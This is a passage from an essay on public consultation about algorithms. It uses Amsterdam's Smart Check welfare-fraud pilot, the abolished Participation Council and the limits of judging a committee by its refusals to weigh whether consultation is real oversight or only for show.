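Critics of consultation also worry that officials hold meetings to make a settled decision look fair. MacCoun had a similar fear about court hearings. The Amsterdam case gives some support to this worry. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin and felt that the council was "being informed". The city now says on its research site that citizen participation played a "crucial role", though the Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before the city did so.

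The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city said it would prepare a replacement and consult other organisations in the meantime. The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check, but benefit recipients lost the body that had objected to the project from the beginning.

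Defenders of consultation can reply that even ignored advice creates a record. The Participation Council's letter stated its objections before the pilot, so outsiders could later compare them with the results. The council's members also got age removed from the model. If they had refused to take part for fear of making the project seem legitimate, the city would probably have tested a worse version.

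The number of proposals a committee refuses can be a misleading measure of its oversight. A committee that never refuses anything may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or it may be so demanding that officials drop their weakest proposals before submitting them. To tell the difference, residents would need to see the first drafts as well as the approved versions.
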